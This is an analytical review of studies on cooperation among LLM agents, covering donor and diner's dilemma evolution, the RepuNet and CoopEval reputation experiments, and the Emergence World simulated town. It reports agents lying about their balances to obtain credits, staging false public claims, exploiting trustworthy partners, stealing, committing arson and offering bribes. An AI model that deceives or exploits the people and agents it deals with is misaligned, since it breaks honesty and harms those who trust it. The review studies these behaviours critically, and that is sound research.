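The neutral row is a reason to read the donor game results with caution, because accuracy rose by 29 points without selection, about half the rise in the market with fines. With ten runs per condition, this rise is not statistically significant, and the program replaced agents more often in the neutral condition than the market with fines did. Still, Pilgrim and colleagues don't rule out that rewriting alone pushed the prompts towards longer and more careful work. Selection clearly had an effect too, since both markets ended with accuracy significantly different from the neutral level.

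Accuracy collapsed in the market that charged for tokens because agents that wrote less also calculated worse. Nobody rewarded wrong answers, and the agents could not have planned the collapse because they knew neither the payment rule nor their results.

### Splitting the bill

A second evolutionary design uses the *diner's dilemma*, in which a group agrees to split a restaurant bill and each member is tempted to order the expensive meal. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) adapted the Smallville town for eight agents running on Llama-3-70B, who ate in two groups of four. The prompt assigned each agent one of four strategies from an older mathematical model by Boyd and Richerson. Easy-going cooperators order the cheap meal and punish no one. Cooperator-punishers order the cheap meal and scold anyone who orders the expensive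 one. Moralists do the same, and also scold agents who fail to punish. Reluctant cooperators order the expensive meal until someone punishes them.

After each meal, an agent compares its payoff with another randomly chosen agent's and may adopt that agent's strategy. The probability of switching is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the other agent's lead in payoff. A lead of 1 unit gives a 73% chance of switching, and a lead of 3 units gives 95%.

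Reluctant cooperators took over when the prompt let the model decide the cost of punishment. They disappeared when punishing cost 1 unit and being punished cost 3 or 6. This agrees with Boyd and Richerson's model, but agreement was almost guaranteed because the agents followed their assigned strategies in every order they placed and a formula decided which strategies spread. The language model mostly carried out the older model's rules in words. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues call the study preliminary. It consists of six simulations, one for each combination of starting mix and punishment cost, and each ran for ten meals.

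### Newer models

The models that Vallinder and Hughes ranked are long out of date, and the closest tests of newer models use other games. For example, *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* tests models such as DeepSeek-V3.1 in a version of the donor game with gossip added.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) tested four newer models on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies and turned them into code. Successful attitudes then spread through a population of 12 until only one was left. When the three attitudes started in equal numbers, the cooperative one won most often in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. Cooperation won most often with GPT-5.4 Mini, reaching 70% of the time under one prompt. Zúñiga Bolívar notes that this reverses the donor game result, in which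 OpenAI's model came last.

The reversal is weaker than it looks. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds between the same two players, so they tested direct reciprocity. The prompt also told the model which attitude to write for, so the result shows which attitude earned more, not which one the model would choose.

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) let 25 models make their own choices. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known end, Anthropic's four frontier models again had the highest cooperation rates, between 69% and 71.5%. The order below them differed from the donor game, since GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash 8.3%.

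Group size may matter as much as the choice of model, and Vallinder and Hughes used no more than 12 agents. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, let agents imitate higher earners and found that larger groups ended up mostly selfish and badly off.

### Generations of agents and releases of models

Vallinder and Hughes present their setup as an idealised model of what happens when companies release new versions of GPT, Gemini or Claude. Users drop agents that do badly, and developers build the next generation on what worked. The experiment shows that one round of testing can miss a slow change. In the best run of each model, Gemini's first generation was almost as generous as Claude's, and a clear difference appeared only in later generations.

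The comparison between generations in the donor game and successive model releases is limited because they inherit different things. In the donor game, the model stays the same and each generation passes a sentence of advice to the next. A new release has new weights, and its training can change its behavior far more than advice does. In Affonso's figures, cooperation in OpenAI's Mini models fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini. Cooperation in Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5% in 2.5 and 56.8% in 3, a rise that could not have been predicted from the flat results of Gemini 1.5 Flash.

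Real selection also uses different criteria. The donor game keeps the agents that end with the most units, whereas customers may choose the cheapest agent. A quality that nobody measures can be lost that way, as in the token market. Developers can also test a model for selfishness and decline to release it, a step the donor game lacks.

A closer match to the experiment is a single model that many companies deploy with different instructions, with each company copying the prompts that seem to work for others. Agents that rewrite their own instructions would speed up this process. But companies would change prompts at different times and their agents would deal with other models, while Vallinder and Hughes replaced half the population at once and never mixed models. Growing cooperation would also not always be welcome. Vallinder and Hughes give the example of agents for competing firms, which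 could cooperate to fix prices at their customers' expense.

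## Whether reputation sustains cooperation in RepuNet and CoopEval

In the donor game, a program kept an accurate record of every gift and showed part of it to the next donor. Two papers examine what language models do with such information in other games. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, present RepuNet, a system in which agents rate and gossip about one another ("MASs" are multi-agent systems). They propose it as a remedy for collapses like those in GovSim, and it raised cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma from 9% to 93%. By contrast, *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ranked reputation last among the four ways of supporting cooperation it compared.

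### How agents judge one another in RepuNet

RepuNet is a set of extra prompts for agents that already have a profile and a memory. After an agent called Elena plays a round with another called David, the harness prompts her to describe his reputation in a few words, judging his trustworthiness, willingness to cooperate and competence. She also grades him, and the grade becomes a score between −1 and 1. If they meet again, she revises her opinion based on the new round. She writes a similar opinion of herself, which Ren and colleagues hope will encourage her to protect her reputation.

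Next, the harness prompts Elena to say whether she wants David as a future partner. If she says yes, a tie forms from her to him, and she cuts it if she later changes her mind. Ties affect which agents meet. Agents start with no ties, and each controls only its own.

Elena can also gossip. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) print the prompts for this in a longer version of the paper with the same title. Elena decides whether to tell anyone about David's behaviour and picks a listener from her network. The listener summarises what she said and rates its credibility on a five-point scale, based on Elena's reputation and on how much past gossip the listener found unreliable. The listener then revises its opinion of David and may cut its tie to him. A listener that has never met David can form an opinion of him but not a tie to him.

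The language model makes all of these judgments, without a formula for the scores. But the prompts supply much of the social norm by telling agents that a good reputation means being honest and helpful. The model has to work out how to apply that norm, for instance to justified refusals.

### Cooperation with and without RepuNet

Each simulation had 20 agents, all running on GPT-4o mini. Ten profiles described a rational, self-interested person, and ten described an altruistic one. Ren and colleagues ran each of three scenarios five times:

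- The Prisoner's Dilemma had the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.
- In the energy scenario, agents decided whether to join a voluntary programme that would help the community but make their own lives less comfortable. They could change their minds after every five rounds of conversation.
- In the investment scenario, a trustee proposed how to divide the returns. If the investor accepted, the money doubled, and the trustee could keep to the agreement or break it.

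The table gives the rates of cooperation, participation and successful investment over the last five rounds.

| Condition | Prisoner's Dilemma | Energy programme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Ratings without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without ratings | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

These are large effects, and they don't depend on one model. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation rose from 10% to 95% with Qwen3 plus and from 25% to 95% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The profiles seem to have mattered much less than the ratings. If all 20 agents played equally often, a rate of 93% means that the self-interested agents cooperated at least 86% of the time, even if the altruists always did. By the same reasoning, the altruists cooperated at most 18% of the time in the condition with neither ratings nor gossip. (The calculation would change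 if agents without ties played fewer games.)

Removing gossip lowered the rates by only 2 to 4 percentage points. Gossip could add little in two of the scenarios because ratings alone already brought cooperation close to its maximum. The gossip was also rather uninformative. An automatic classifier labelled about 90% of it in the energy scenario as positive, and praise does little to warn others about a cheat. Ren and colleagues contrast this with human gossip, which tends to be less positive.

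Gossip had little effect on cooperation in RepuNet, which still reached 90% in the Prisoner's Dilemma without it. In that condition, Elena's opinion of David comes only from her own dealings with him, so her treatment of him is direct reciprocity with better records and a choice of partners. Most of RepuNet's benefit therefore didn't depend on indirect reciprocity.

In Ren and colleagues' figures, cooperation fell below 20% only when agents had neither reputations nor gossip, although in the text they mention only the lack of reputations. With gossip alone, the cooperation rate in the Prisoner's Dilemma was 46%, but the runs varied widely.

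It is unclear how much the ties contributed to cooperation. Snapshots of one run per scenario show cooperative agents forming clusters while low-rated agents lose their connections, as one would expect if the threat of isolation supported cooperation. But no condition removed the ties and kept the ratings, and even the agents without RepuNet interacted through a network. The strong correlation between agents' scores and their cooperation does not settle the question either, because the agents based the scores on that same behaviour.

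### Four games and four mechanisms in CoopEval

Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and both the reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Gemini 3 Flash. They told every agent to maximise its own points. They gave the actions neutral labels to make the models less likely to rely on familiar strategies, but Gemini still identified the game as "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma" in one published response.

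They used four social dilemmas:

- The Prisoner's Dilemma paid 3, 2, 1 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0.
- In the public goods game, three players each keep one unit or put it into a pot, which grows by half and is split three ways. Each contributed unit brings its owner back only half a unit. Everyone gets 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does.
- In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2 and the other earns the lower price minus 2. If they match, both earn that price. Each seller gains by going one below the other, until both charge 2.
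- In the trust game, an investor has given a partner $1 and decides whether to add $4 more. The partner turns each dollar into four and, without seeing the investor's choice, either shares the proceeds equally or keeps them. They get $10 each if the investor adds the money and the partner shares, and $4 each if neither does.

CoopEval adds one of four mechanisms to each game. Under *repetition*, the same players meet again and remember earlier rounds. Under *reputation*, players get new, randomly chosen partners each round and see a record of those partners' games. The basic record covers only the partner's own games, and a fuller version adds the earlier games of the agents that the partner played against. *Mediation* lets players hand their decision to a third party whose plan they know in advance. A *contract* specifies payments between players for particular actions.

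In the repetition and reputation games, agents saw the past three rounds and knew that another round would follow with probability 0.8. Tewolde and colleagues ran every combination of game, mechanism and models three times, which produced 8,586 decisions per model and more than 50,000 overall. Three runs are too few to support strong conclusions about any one match-up, so the useful evidence comes from the averages.

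Selfish players had enough reason to cooperate under these settings. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gains 1 point by defecting against a cooperator. If partners then defect for the three rounds in which the offence is visible, the player loses 1 point in each, for an expected loss of 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 points. Tewolde and colleagues prove more generally that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under all four mechanisms, although the guarantee is weaker when players see only a few past rounds. Universal defection is also an equilibrium, as it is in the ordinary repeated game.

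### How contracts and mediators change the incentives

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a contract could require a defector to give 3 points to a cooperating partner. The row player's points are listed first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **Defect** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

The contract reduces the payoff for defecting against a cooperator from 5 points to 5 − 3 = 2, which is less than the 3 points from cooperating. It also raises the payoff for cooperating against a defector from 0 to 0 + 3 = 3, which is more than the 1 point from defecting. Cooperation is therefore better whatever the other player does, and neither player needs to trust the other or expect to meet again. Any transfer above 2 points would have this effect. The players' combined payoff is still 5 when only one of them cooperates.

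A mediator can get a similar result without payments. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. If the other player delegates, a player earns 3 by delegating too, but only 1 by defecting independently, because the mediator then defects as well. If the other player defects independently, delegating and defecting both earn 1. If the mediator instead cooperated for a lone delegator, that player would earn nothing against a defector.

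The agents in CoopEval had to design these arrangements themselves. Each proposed a contract or a mediator, all of them voted on the proposals, and a contract took effect only if every player signed it. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as any alternative, whatever the other players did, compared with 81% in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A few poor proposals didn't matter much, because the group needed only one good one.

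However, contracts did not benefit every agent. Claude averaged 0.85 points in the public goods game with contracts, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected. This figure varied a lot between repeats. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice under contracts.

### Results by mechanism

When the agents played each game only once with no mechanism, all the recent models defected almost every time. These included Qwen3-30B and the version of Gemini without reasoning, although earlier studies had attributed such selfishness to training models to reason. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games, and it earned less as a result. These results don't conflict with Affonso's finding that Claude models often cooperated in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known end, because that game had more than one round.

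The next table shows the average payoffs on a common scale, where 0% is what players earn if everyone defects and 100% is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Reputation, basic record | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
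| Reputation, fuller record | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

Repetition worked fairly well when the partner stayed the same. When partners changed every round, the average fell from 59% to 32% or less, even though agents could see their new partners' records. The fall was steepest in the traveler's dilemma, where reputation did no better than no mechanism. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that free-riding is more likely to go unpunished when partners keep changing, and that a few uncooperative agents can undermine everyone's interactions. Retaliating against one of them also leaves a defection on a player's own record, the same problem of justified refusal that arises in the donor game.

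Contracts and mediation did better partly because they require less foresight. Once a good contract is in force, an agent only has to compare a few numbers. Mediation was harder for the weaker models. With a mediator, GPT-4o reached 24% on the common scale, while Claude and both versions of Gemini reached 85% or more. One cause was that GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as the best option in its written reasoning but chose at random anyway to "stay unpredictable".

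All these averages come from cross-play in which every model is equally common. Tewolde and colleagues also calculated what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that earned more. Cooperation rose to between 99% and 100% with repetition, mediation or contracts, and fell to 2% without a mechanism. They could not do this calculation for reputation, because an agent's earnings under that mechanism depend on the whole changing group rather than on a fixed set of partners. Reputation ranked last with the original mix of models, but it is unknown whether it would still rank last after such a shift.

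### A market with 18 agents

A study of a simulated market supports the high ranking of mediation. According to Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, Ng and Shen had 18 agents trade under several institutions and compared the results. A mediator that gave both trading partners a guarantee did better than either costly sanctions or a court that used a public ledger to check complaints. Ng and Shen concluded that preventing defection works better than punishing it.

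Hyland-Wood and colleagues' mediator secured trades, while the one in CoopEval chose moves on behalf of the players. Both protect a cooperator before anyone can cheat. Sanctions and courts act afterwards, and they depend on someone paying for the sanction or filing the complaint, and on the offender responding to the penalty. The main offender in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulated town did not respond. Reputation has the same weakness, because it protects no one in the current round and relies on later partners to respond.

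Traders must be able to trust whoever provides a guarantee, and contracts need an outside party that can observe the actions and collect the payments. In CoopEval, a program did this perfectly and at no charge. Agents from different companies that trade with each other may have no such party, and a shared record of past behaviour may then be their best option.

### Why both verdicts can hold

RepuNet and CoopEval agree more than their headlines suggest, since both found that reputation raised cooperation. It rose from 9% to 93% in RepuNet and from 10% to about 40% in CoopEval. CoopEval's percentages are also cooperation rates because each cooperative move in its version of the Prisoner's Dilemma adds exactly 1 point to the pair's total, though later rounds count for less. The papers disagree on the size of the effect, and several differences between their designs could explain this.

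| | RepuNet | CoopEval |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | the same system with parts removed | no mechanism and three rival mechanisms |
| Partners | agents form and cut ties, and can meet again | random, and new each round |
| Information | written opinions, scores and gossip | moves and points from three rounds |
| Models | one model per run, with ten altruistic profiles | six mixed models, all told to maximise points |

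Ren and colleagues did not compare RepuNet with contracts or a mediator, so their results do not show whether reputation is the best way to sustain cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues tested a simpler form of reputation, with no gossip, written opinions or choice of partner.

The most important difference is probably the choice of partners. A defector in RepuNet can lose its ties, while one in CoopEval always gets another partner in the next round. CoopEval's own results support this. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma was 77% when agents kept the same partner, much closer to RepuNet's 90% without gossip than to the 41% with strangers.

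The models are a less likely explanation for the gap, because RepuNet worked about equally well with three models from different companies, though none was as recent as the best ones in CoopEval. The altruistic profiles may have helped more, because agents can only keep cooperative partners if some agents cooperate first. Running RepuNet with random partners, or letting CoopEval's agents refuse a partner, would show how much of the gap comes from partner choice, but neither team did this.

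### Did the agents use the reputations?

An agent uses reputations fully only if it treats partners differently depending on their records and behaves better when others will see its own record.

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested both responses with five small open-weight models. In each trial, an agent played one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a stranger who had a public score between −5 and 5 and a matching history. Models trained to reason cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones, compared with 37 points for ordinary instruction-tuned models. So even small models respond to a reputation when the prompt presents it as a simple score.

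The agents' own scores had much less effect on their choices. In half the trials, the prompt included a statement that future opponents would see the agent's choice. This raised cooperation by 12 points in the reasoning models and 4 in the others. There were no future opponents, so the trials measured a reaction to the wording, not to actual consequences. When their choice was private, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against a stranger with a perfect score of 5 than against one with a 4. Jung and colleagues read this as a tendency to exploit the most trustworthy partners.

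The agents in CoopEval responded strongly to bad records but little to good ones. They defected between 80% and 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet. This suggests that a good record earned an agent no better treatment than a blank one, which would leave agents little reason to build one. However, partners lacked a record only in the first round, so a general decline in cooperation over time would produce the same pattern.

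With the basic record, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell from 54% to 41% to 32% as the chance of another round rose from 0.7 to 0.8 to 0.9. It should have risen, because a good reputation is worth more when the game is more likely to continue. The pattern was less regular with the fuller record (47%, 36% and 41%), but it did not show the expected rise either. These agents do not seem to have weighed the future value of a good reputation.

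The fuller record did not help, although it contains what an agent needs to tell a justified refusal from a selfish one. Vallinder and Hughes had found that a longer trace helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the donor game. The format may be one reason for the difference. CoopEval showed its agents nested lists of games, while the donor game summarised each earlier gift in a short line. Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge that their presentation may be to blame.

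The agents did much better when there was no temptation to cheat. Tewolde and colleagues included the stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is the best response to a partner who cooperates, and the only risk is that the partner won't. Average payoffs rose from 3.67 out of 5 without a mechanism to 4.96 with the basic record, which was higher than with contracts or a mediator. The records may have reassured agents about their partners, or playing several rounds may have been enough.

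Cooperation in RepuNet clearly depended on the rating system, since it fell from about 93% to 9% without ratings. It is less clear that agents used the ratings of particular partners. To produce the ratings, agents answer questions after every round about honesty and helpfulness, including their own. Answering those questions could make an agent more cooperative even if nobody ever acted on the answers. A simple control would be to shuffle the ratings so that each agent saw opinions about the wrong partners. If cooperation stayed near 93%, the questions would explain it, whereas a fall towards 9% would mean that agents relied on the reputations.

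## Emergence World, a simulated town run for fifteen days

Most of the games so far end within 30 rounds, which is too short to show whether agents behave consistently over time. In spring 2026 the company Emergence AI ran five copies of a simulated town for 15 days each. Every copy had ten agents with the same roles and rules, and only the language models differed. One town kept all its agents and recorded no crimes, while another lost every agent in about four days. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform and presents these contrasts as examples of what long runs can reveal, though press reports mostly treated them as a ranking of the models.

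### How the town works

The town has more than 40 places, including a library, a town hall and a police station. It also has New York's weather, live news and limited internet access. The agents act only through tools, and they have more than 120. Many tools work only in a particular place. For example, an agent has to walk to the library to do research.

Agents in Emergence World have three kinds of memory, while Smallville's agents had a single memory stream. The harness automatically writes events to an episodic memory, which the agent can search. The agent also keeps a diary of its own summaries. A third store holds a label and a history for each other agent, including how much the agent trusts them.

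Each agent has four needs (knowledge, self-care, energy and influence), scored from 0 to 100. Energy falls constantly, and an agent whose energy reaches zero dies. To recharge, an agent must go home and spend credits, the town's currency. Each agent starts with 3 credits and can earn more by pitching its recent achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant. Agents can also ask for credits or steal them.

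The prompt is inconsistent about violence. It lists punching and intimidating others, along with writing good blog posts, as ways to gain influence, but then adds that physical violence is criminal. The "conflict mediator" role is even supposed to create conflict, including through physical confrontations, and the intelligence specialist is told to "take what you can". The crime figures therefore partly measure how each model handles contradictory instructions.

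Any agent could propose a law, which passed if 70% of the agents supported it. In a full town, the proposer needed the support of six others. A separate language model, the town hall administrator, then carried out the decision, which could change the constitution, add a tool, or create or remove an agent. Apart from such votes, nothing enforced the rules. Agents could report a crime at the police station, but Hyland-Wood and colleagues point out that a report had no effect. Emergence AI designed it this way to see whether agents would follow rules without enforcement.

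### Five populations

The table shows the models, the survivors and the number of crimes in the company's own count.

| World | Models | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini | Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Mixed | 2 Claude, 2 GPT-5-mini, 3 Grok, 3 Gemini | 3 | 352 |
| Grok | Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 0 | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 |

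Akkil and colleagues chose mostly cheap models because running ten agents for two weeks is expensive. They describe the models as matched by cost, but Claude Sonnet is a mid-range model and the other three are their makers' small or fast ones. This difference may have helped the Claude world. Newer models have since replaced all four.

### Why the agents died

Agents could die only by running out of energy or by being voted out, though theft could contribute to a death by leaving the victim unable to recharge. Crime had little relation to survival across the five worlds. Nobody died in the Gemini world, where agents committed 683 crimes over 150 agent-days, or about 4.6 per agent per day. Everybody died in the Grok world, where the rate was at least as high, with 183 crimes over at most 40 agent-days. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes and were all dead within seven days. According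 to *Emergence World*, Emergence AI's blog post announcing the results, they failed to take the actions they needed to survive.

Failure to recharge probably explains much of the Grok collapse too. One Grok agent told the others it was dying and asked for 1 credit, though it held about 15, and it never recharged. The headline of *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) puts Grok's crimes and its extinction side by side, which may lead readers to assume that one caused the other.

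Agents in the Mixed world voted to remove at least one agent. Mira, which ran on Gemini, cast the deciding vote for its own removal and called this in its diary "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". Emergence AI describes the episode as a milestone, but it is a single event, and the diary entry is weak evidence of why the model voted as it did.

### Counting the crimes and the days

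The figure of 683 crimes comes from the company's post. Akkil and colleagues use a narrower definition that covers only successful punches, thefts and acts of arson. In the Mixed world, for example, the post has 352 crimes and the paper has 237 violations. The documentation in Emergence AI's *Emergence World* code repository also lists intimidation as a crime, which probably explains much of the gap. It may not explain all of it, because the 237 violations include at least one threat, which the narrower definition should exclude.

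A third set of numbers is higher still, with 1,018 for the Gemini world and 600 for the Mixed world. These are raw flags from a language model that labelled every action in the logs, not counts of crimes. The model also flagged failed attempts, and it flagged a crime again when an agent wrote about it in its memory.

Akkil and colleagues say in one place that the runs lasted 15 "real-time" days and in another that they lasted 15 days of "simulated time". Both are correct because the town's clock follows New York time, so a simulated day lasts one real day. The daily figures cover 17 calendar dates, from 29 March to 14 April, which fits the "just over two weeks" reported by Desmarais (2026).

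Agents given the same amount of time were not always equally active. The agent called Kade ran on Claude in both the Claude world and the Mixed world, but it took 1,826 actions in the first and 4,122 in the second. Comparisons of totals therefore need to adjust for how much the agents did.

### Votes, laws and relationships

Akkil and colleagues score each world on 11 measures, which they call Agent World Indicators. Besides survival and crime, these cover voting, new laws, relationships, the economy, public writing, the use of places and tools, and dishonesty.

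The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favour. Angelo reports 332 votes in favour, but 332 is the total. The 98% share of favourable votes also does not mean that 98% of the proposals passed. If each proposal needed six votes besides the proposer's, the roughly 325 favourable votes were enough to pass at most 54 proposals.

Akkil and colleagues consider approval between 55% and 85% healthy and anything higher a sign of rubber-stamping. Their rules raise the approval rate somewhat, because a proposal passes automatically at the sixth extra vote, before slower opponents can vote. But if a third of the town had opposed a typical proposal and voted as promptly as everyone else, far more than 2% of the votes would have been against. The Claude agents did agree on almost everything, even though the prompt told them not to vote for every proposal.

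They also passed laws quickly. On the first day they adopted twelve measures, including a tax on inactivity, a rule that research claims must be testable, and a reputation system with "earned trust scores". By the end they had added 32 articles to the constitution, compared with 15 in the Mixed world, 12 in the Gemini world and none in the other two. This count does not measure whether anyone obeyed the articles. It would be especially useful to know whether the trust scores changed how agents treated one another, because CoopEval's agents made little use of good records.

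Agents in the Mixed world cast the most votes and were the most divided, with approval near 55%. The GPT-5-mini agents never voted.

To measure relationships, Akkil and colleagues counted how many of the 90 possible one-way links the agents had labelled, using 20 types such as collaborator, rival and best friend. They also calculated Simpson's index, the chance that two links drawn at random (with replacement) have different types.

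| World | Links labelled | Types used | Simpson's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 48% | 9 of 20 | 0.68 |
| Mixed | 38% | 12 of 20 | 0.81 |
| Claude | 36% | 5 of 20 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5-mini | 1% | 1 of 20 | 0 |

The world with the most crime had the densest network. Labelling another agent a rival counts as a link, so density reflects how much agents keep track of one another but is a poor measure of whether they get along.

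The measure of inequality, the Gini coefficient, has a different problem, because its maximum depends on how many agents are counted. It is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and rises as wealth becomes concentrated. It was 0.59 in the Mixed world, 0.51 in the Gemini world and 0.48 in the Claude world. Akkil and colleagues calculate it only for survivors, and the highest possible value is 0.67 for three agents, compared with 0.9 for ten. The Mixed world's three survivors were close to the maximum, with one agent holding nearly all the credits, so the raw figures understate the difference between the worlds.

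### Checking lies against the ledger

Punches and thefts leave a record because each has its own tool, but lies appear only in what the agents write. To find lies, Akkil and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read all 70,489 actions from the five worlds in batches of 50 and flag any deception. They checked the flags against the town's records, mainly the ledger that lists every transfer, theft and grant of credits.

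Typically, a lying agent would tell several others that it had no credits and would soon shut down unless they sent it one, when the ledger showed that it had credits left. Such lies exploit the cooperation the town depends on, since agents who believe them give up credits they may need to stay alive.

| World | Flags | Confirmed as false | Declared experiments | Wrongly flagged | Impossible to check |
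|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 18 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 28 | 12 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini | 16 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The crime-free Claude world had the most confirmed deception. In all 18 cases, an agent falsely pleaded poverty. Claude agents also ran the 11 declared experiments, in which they deliberately published false claims to see how the town would react. Akkil and colleagues leave open whether these experiments should count as violations.

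The audit also showed that the unchecked flags were unreliable, upholding fewer than half of those in the Mixed world. In several cases the classifier had flagged a true accusation as a fabrication, so a study that relied on the classifier alone would have counted agents as liars for honestly reporting crimes such as theft.

The Claude world's lead is smaller than it looks. An agent that sends the same false plea to five others receives five flags, and all 29 flags come from about six episodes. The Claude world had 18 confirmed cases in about 15 days and the Grok world had 4 in about four days, so their daily rates were similar. The Gemini world had a lower rate, but the classifier was from the same family of models and may have missed some of its lies.

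The timing of the Claude flags may be the most useful result here on persistence. The daily figures show no flags until 7 April, the tenth date in the log, and then 29 in the last eight days. A one-week test would have found a town without crime or detectable lies. Akkil and colleagues argue that the first week is enough to tell where a world is heading. That holds for crime but not for honesty in the Claude world. About six episodes in one run are only weak evidence of drift, and the agents' laws, which rewarded experiments that tested public claims, may also have contributed.

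The ledger can show that a statement was false, but not that the agent knew it. The false pleas are fairly convincing evidence of lying because the prompt shows each agent its current balance. Other cases are less clear. Two seconds after a transfer failed, Genome, an agent in the Mixed world, announced that it had sent the credit. This could be a simple mistake, like the imaginary bagel in *Project Sid*. Akkil and colleagues also count a claim about an agent called Lux as misinformation because no such agent existed. But the town hall had marked a proposal to create Lux as implemented, so agents had some reason to believe Lux existed.

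The same check removed nearly all the apparent corruption. Grok agents made about 25 offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes. Across all five worlds, no bribe was completed and only two vote trades went through. One trade involved no money, and in the other the recipient returned the payment.

Akkil and colleagues are inconsistent about whether lying was against the rules. They list deception among the prohibited acts when describing the experiment, but define this indicator as covering conduct that breaks no explicit rule. The published constitution and prompts ban violence, theft and arson, but not lying in general. The Claude agents' record may therefore reflect a model that follows written rules closely and is less careful where there are none.

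### Do agents take on the norms around them?

Akkil and colleagues argue that an agent's safety depends partly on the population it lives in. They call this *normative drift*, although their main evidence compares different worlds and does not track gradual change within one. The table gives violations as a share of each model's actions.

| Model | In its own world | In the Mixed world | Violations in the Mixed world |
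|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% | 219, by three agents |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% | 10, by two of the three agents |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% | 5, by two agents |
| Claude | 0% | 0.04% | 3, by one of the two agents |

The claim that attracted the most attention is that peaceful Claude agents turned to crime among badly behaved agents. Emergence AI wrote that they adopted "coercive tactics like intimidation and theft". The claim is based on 3 acts out of 8,168, all by one Claude agent, Kade, against Flora, an agent running on Gemini. Flora had burned down Kade's home and the public library twice each. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora once and then stole from it twice. The other Claude agent, Lovely, committed no violations.

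This looks more like retaliation than a new norm. Nobody burned down Kade's home in the Claude world, so Kade could have been just as willing to retaliate there but had no occasion to. Crimes against agents who had done nothing to Kade would be better evidence that it had adopted its neighbours' standards. The numbers are also very small. If Kade had the same tendency to commit violations in both worlds, its 1,826 actions in the Claude world would have produced 1.3 violations on average, and none about a quarter of the time.

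The Grok agents changed much more. In the Mixed world, they committed 10 violations in 2,277 actions. At the Grok world's rate, they would have committed about 105. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the law-abiding majority restrained them. That could be right, but the comparison is between ten agents in one run and three in another, and one agent, Blackbox, committed nine of the ten violations.

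The two groups also had different roles. In the Grok world, the conflict mediator and the resource strategist were fighting within hours of the start, while in the Mixed world Gemini held both roles. Retaliation may also have mattered. On the first evening of the Grok world, Blackbox punched the mediator, who hit back within the same minute, and a chain of threats and thefts followed. A Grok agent whose neighbours don't hit back has fewer fights to continue, so its surroundings would affect its behaviour through direct reciprocity without changing its norms. Comparing the same roles across several runs would help separate these explanations.

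Akkil and colleagues also describe the Mixed world in two incompatible ways. They attribute Grok's improvement to a "low-violation majority", then praise the two Claude agents for continuing their research despite a "high-violation majority". The first description is right by headcount, since two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations. If the same neighbours can explain both a fall in one model's violations and a rise in another's, researchers need to specify in advance which change they expect.

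Crime in the Mixed world rose steeply and then levelled off, which Akkil and colleagues take as a possible sign of growing restraint. A simpler explanation, given in the company's post, is that seven of the ten agents had died. Kade and Lovely, who were among the survivors, had committed 3 violations between them.

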